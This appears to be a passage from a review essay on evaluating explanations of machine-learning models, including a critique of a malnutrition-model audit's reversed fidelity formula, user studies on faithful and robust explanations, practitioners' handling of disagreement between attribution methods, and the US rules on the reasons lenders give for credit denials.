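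Saturation affected the image tests too. The network was more than 99 percent confident on 59 percent of the test images. When the pixels with the most negative attributions were removed first, SHAP and gradient × input did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80 percent or less.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed case for tabular data. It audits explanations of models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The data have 83 features but only 253 records, with just three in the mildest category. All three main classifiers had a test AUC (a measure of how well a model separates the classes, with a maximum of 1) above 0.99. The audit covered 30 test rows.

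For each row, they replaced the top k features with their averages and computed

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x∖top k)| / |f(x)|

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. They call Fₖ fidelity. These are its average values:

| Classifier and method | 3 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
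| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

XGBoost's fidelity stays near 0.62 no matter how many features are removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that the metric can no longer be used to tell good explanations from bad ones. Their conclusion is sound, but overconfidence is a doubtful cause, because fidelity would be close to 1 if removing features hardly changed XGBoost's output. A value of 0.62 means that removing three features changed the output by 38 percent on average. Removing 79 more changed almost nothing.

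Another possibility is that one or two features decide XGBoost's output and both SHAP and LIME include them in their top three. The flat line would then be a success for both methods. Removing three random features, which the audit does not do, would help to distinguish these readings. If the score stayed at 0.62, the metric would not be separating SHAP's and LIME's choices from random ones, whereas a rise toward 1 would mean that both methods had found features that matter to the model.

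The last column of the table carries almost no information about the explanations. Replacing 82 of the 83 features leaves nearly the same row for SHAP as for LIME, so their scores have to converge, as they do for all three classifiers.

### A score that runs backwards

The formula for Fₖ gives 1 when removing the top features doesn't change the prediction, but Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it in the opposite way. They write that a fidelity near 1 means removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, and that a fidelity near 0 means the explanation highlights features the model doesn't rely on.

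The published numbers appear to follow the formula. For the neural network with LIME, fidelity falls from 0.984 to 0.734 as the number of removed features rises from 3 to 82. Under the formula, this means the change in output grows from 1.6 to 26.6 percent, as expected when more features are removed. If the text were correct, removing three features would change the output more than removing those three and 79 others.

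This reverses one of the audit's findings. Removing LIME's top three features changed the network's output by only 1.6 percent, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1 percent. Yet Ralinirina and colleagues conclude from LIME's score of 0.984 that its top three features are "genuinely important" to the network. A comparison with random explanations would probably have exposed the error, since features picked at random often have little effect and would have scored very well.

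### What a combined score hides

The audit averages robustness and fidelity into a single "Trust Score". Robustness is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the explanations of a row and of ten noisy copies. Since the average treats high fidelity as good, the reversed formula carries over into the final ranking. Replacing fidelity with 1 − fidelity, the average relative change in output, corrects the direction:

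| Classifier and method | Robustness | Fidelity as printed | Trust Score (rank) | Corrected score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 (1) | 0.552 (2) |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 (2) | 0.427 (6) |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 (3) | 0.679 (1) |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 (4) | 0.443 (5) |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 (5) | 0.465 (4) |
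| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 (6) | 0.518 (3) |

With the direction corrected, the neural network with LIME drops from second place to last, and XGBoost with SHAP rises from third to first. Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, now lowers the Trust Score for both XGBoost pairs and for the neural network with SHAP, and leaves the other three pairs almost unchanged. Before the correction, it appeared to improve the score for all six.

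The narrow confidence intervals do not reveal the problem because they measure only variation between samples, not whether the formula's direction is correct. For XGBoost with SHAP, the interval runs from 0.798 to 0.800.

Even with the correct direction, an average of fidelity and robustness does not show which one failed. Suppose a method lists applying online as the only reason for every loan decision, although the classifier ignores that feature. Its robustness is 1, and removing the feature changes nothing, so the printed formula gives it a fidelity of 1 and a Trust Score of 1. The corrected formula gives it a Trust Score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which would still place it above three of the six pairs in the audit.

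A similar effect may have helped XGBoost with SHAP rank first. For some rows, TreeSHAP returned zero for every feature. The audit adds a tiny constant to each value and rescales the list, so an all-zero explanation becomes one that gives all 83 features equal importance. If the noisy copies of a row also produce all zeros, the explanations match and receive a perfect robustness score, even though they identify no important features. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that "the model already knows the answer", which is hard to reconcile with local accuracy. That property allows an all-zero explanation only if the prediction equals the average prediction, which would be unusual for a confident prediction. The zeros may instead come from the software or from the choice of which class's output to explain.

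Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance, and they suggest weighting robustness more heavily for non-technical audiences and fidelity more heavily for regulators. Changing the weights would still allow a high score on one property to offset a failure on the other. A separate minimum for each would exclude the explanation that always gives the online application as the reason, and reporting both numbers would show why. Good scores on both would still not rule out deception, since people can deliberately manipulate explanations, as Sarpong and Commey note.

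## What users of explanations need

Anyone setting separate minimums for faithfulness and robustness needs to know how people will use the explanations. A bank's compliance officer may want to check whether the classifier used an applicant's sex. A declined applicant may want to know whether paying off a loan would help. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such tasks call for different properties.

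### Auditing a model and asking "what if"

Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants treated imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Each alien had a short list of numerical measurements, such as pulse rate and "glow", and the explanation gave one number per measurement. The format was tabular, but the outputs came from hand-written formulas, with no real dataset or trained classifier.

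Each participant did one task with one type of explanation. The explanations were faithful, robust, sparse (with only two non-zero numbers), or both sparse and robust. Participants studied 10 examples with answers and then answered 30 questions. The median group had only 10 people.

In the auditing task, participants decided whether a doctor had used glow, a forbidden measurement, to diagnose a particular alien. Faithful explanations led to better answers than each of the other three types (p < 0.01 for each). The robust explanations were the same for every alien, so they could not show that the doctor had used glow for one alien but not another. The sparse ones left out most measurements, and one participant noticed that they gave glow a zero even when the doctor had used it.

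In the "what if" task, participants decided whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. Among all participants, robust explanations outperformed only sparse explanations. They outperformed faithful explanations only among the top-scoring half of each group. Tadesse and colleagues omit this restriction when they cite the result to argue that users should be able to choose their own mixture of properties.

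Selecting the top half of each group makes a chance difference look more convincing. If two types of explanation were equally good, all of one group's top five would outscore all of the other's about 1.6 percent of the time, with ten people per group and no ties. For two groups of five not selected by score, the figure is 0.4 percent. But groups of ten are too small to rule out a real benefit across all participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, or about 6 of the 30 questions. Nofshin and colleagues report p-values but no effect sizes.

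#### Why the robust explanation helped

The formula in the "what if" task was a sum of terms of the form 5 sin(20x) + wx, each a linear trend plus an oscillation. The robust explanation listed the trend weights w. The faithful explanation came from a line fitted to the formula very near the alien's measurements, so it followed the oscillation.

In one question, a measurement with a trend weight of 20 fell by 15. The trend lowered the risk score by 300, and the ripple could change it by at most 10. The exact slope at a single point is 20 + 100 cos(20x), which is negative for about 44 percent of values of x. Someone who relied on that slope would often predict the wrong direction, while the trend weight always gives the right one.

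For a change of this size, the robust explanation was therefore also more faithful. The result supports testing faithfulness over changes as large as the ones users ask about. It is weaker evidence that robustness itself helps, and it does not show whether a slightly more robust explanation would be useful, because the robust explanations in this study never changed.

Some participants given robust explanations also did well by ignoring them and finding patterns in the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore.

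### How much faithfulness people need

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the faithfulness of explanations in a study of 200 participants, using time series instead of tables. Each series contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random movements of similar size. A highlighted region showed the part a simulated AI had supposedly used, and it overlapped the true location by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 more trials without feedback, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

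| Overlap with true location | Mean accuracy | Described the correct rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Compared with full overlap, participants' accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70 percent overlap and 0.87 lower at 55 percent. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent matters most for choosing between two fairly good methods, but it was inconclusive. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80 percent of the answers right, so faithfulness alone was not enough for most of them.

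The percentages do not translate directly to tabular data, where an explanation can credit the wrong column entirely, whereas a slightly misplaced highlighted region still covers part of the right answer. An overlap of 85 percent is also unrelated to a faithfulness correlation of 0.85. Baer and colleagues suggest that the same kind of experiment could test robustness, which they did not vary.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

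At 70 and 55 percent overlap, more than a third of participants agreed that they understood the AI, although average accuracy was close to chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been a poor way to find out which explanations misled people.

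Preferences about robustness also conflict. Learning-science experts in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) objected to inconsistent explanations from models, but not to inconsistency among human educators. Nofshin and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues in which experts liked LIME's explanations least because they varied so little. Neither preference is evidence of which explanations lead to better decisions.

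Robustness matters in practice because, as Subhash and colleagues point out, people often assume that an explanation for one case also applies to similar cases. If it does not, even a faithful explanation can mislead them about those cases.

Explanations that score well on faithfulness measures are not necessarily useful. In research on image classifiers, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports no correlation between faithfulness scores and how much explanations helped people. Even faithful attributions failed to help when the classes looked too similar. Highlighting the right part of an image is little use to someone who cannot see what distinguishes it. This problem may be less severe for tables, because a column name and value are easier to read than a highlighted image region.

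### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four considered the attribution values of different methods not directly comparable. They instead looked for differences in the top features (21 people), the signs (19) or the order of the top features (18).

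Two correct explanations can also differ in their signs and rankings. In the earlier debt example, an applicant who paid less than the average had a positive slope and a negative contribution, and both were correct. One data scientist, however, described a loan denial in which one method gave bankruptcy a positive attribution and another gave it a negative one, and concluded that only the first supported trusting the prediction.

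Krishna and colleagues found the same division on the COMPAS and German credit datasets. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which report slopes, agreed strongly, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which report contributions. Pairs that mixed a slope method with a contribution method disagreed strongly.

A separate survey asked 25 people from universities and companies to compare pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the seven features of COMPAS. They saw at least some disagreement in 96 percent of their comparisons. When they explained which method they would rely on, three reasons were common:

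- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33 percent).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32 percent).
- LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data (23 percent).

None of these reasons involves testing the explanation on the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately reflect a mistake in the model. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of disagreements, the most of any method, but that figure pools its comparisons with five other methods, so it does not show how often they chose it over LIME.

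The survey also asked how people handle disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, 7 used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no clear way to decide, and 2 suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper reports that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which appears to mean 12 of these 14 people. That sample is far too small to estimate how common the problem is in the profession.

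### Giving reasons for a credit denial

Lenders in the United States must send declined applicants a notice of the principal reasons for the decision, so they cannot settle such disagreements by personal taste. Shanklin and colleagues used these notices to examine how far a legal setting determines the right measure of faithfulness. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender would therefore break the rule by giving a plausible reason that the model did not use. Lenders also may not leave out a principal reason.

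According to Shanklin and colleagues, this duty remains in force. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, withdrew its guidance confirming that the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the law and the official interpretation did not change. A final rule in 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory effects, but kept the notice requirement.

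The notices are meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, by requiring them to explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct errors. These two purposes resemble the two tasks in the alien experiment.

#### What the rule settles

A notice gives the reasons for a decision but doesn't have to state how much each one mattered or how it affected the applicant. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether the method selects the right factors, and can give less weight to measures such as infidelity that penalize errors in the attribution values.

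The setting also narrows the choice of baseline. The official interpretation describes two acceptable baselines, the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the average of all applicants. The two can give different reasons for the same decision. Suppose an applicant scores 40 points for payment history and 30 for income. Applicants at or slightly above the passing score average 60 and 45, so payment history has the larger shortfall, 20 points against 15. All applicants together average 55 on both, so by that baseline income has the larger shortfall, 25 points against 15.

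Shanklin and colleagues favor a baseline close to the approval cutoff, because the notice should explain why the lender denied the applicant instead of approving them. They examine a procedure by Wells Fargo researchers that computes Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and names the factors with the largest values. The procedure allows a baseline near the cutoff, but its published example uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

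#### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not determine how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. If the notice has room for two reasons, three reasonable selection rules give three different notices:

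| Selection rule | Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects when corrected alone | Credit history, utilization | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Delinquency, and either credit history or utilization | 7 |

The Shapley notice omits utilization, although correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor alone. If utilization was misreported, the applicant would have no reason to check it. But ranking factors by their separate effects, like ablation, gives no credit to either of two problems when one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are relevant to the choice of ranking method but don't provide a rule for making it.

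#### Similar applicants with different reasons

None of the provisions that Shanklin and colleagues discuss requires similar applicants to receive similar reasons, but two nearly identical applicants could reasonably ask why their notices differ.

The model may really treat them differently, for example because their incomes fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Accurate notices should then differ.

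The cause may also be a near tie between two factors for the last place on the notice. If their contributions are 1.01 and 1.00 for one applicant and 1.00 and 1.01 for the other, the stated reason changes although the attribution hardly does, and max-sensitivity would be only 0.014. A lender should therefore measure robustness on the final list of reasons as well as on the attribution values, and could name both factors when they are this close.

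Random sampling is the hardest cause to defend. Hwang and colleagues found that two KernelSHAP runs on the same borrower can produce different top three features, so a lender could send different notices to the same applicant. The random draw is not a factor in the model's decision, so the explanations are arguably inaccurate under the rule as well as unrepeatable.

Lenders can often compute Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them by sampling. The Wells Fargo procedure, for example, groups related features into factors and uses a single reference applicant. With ten factors, there are only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.
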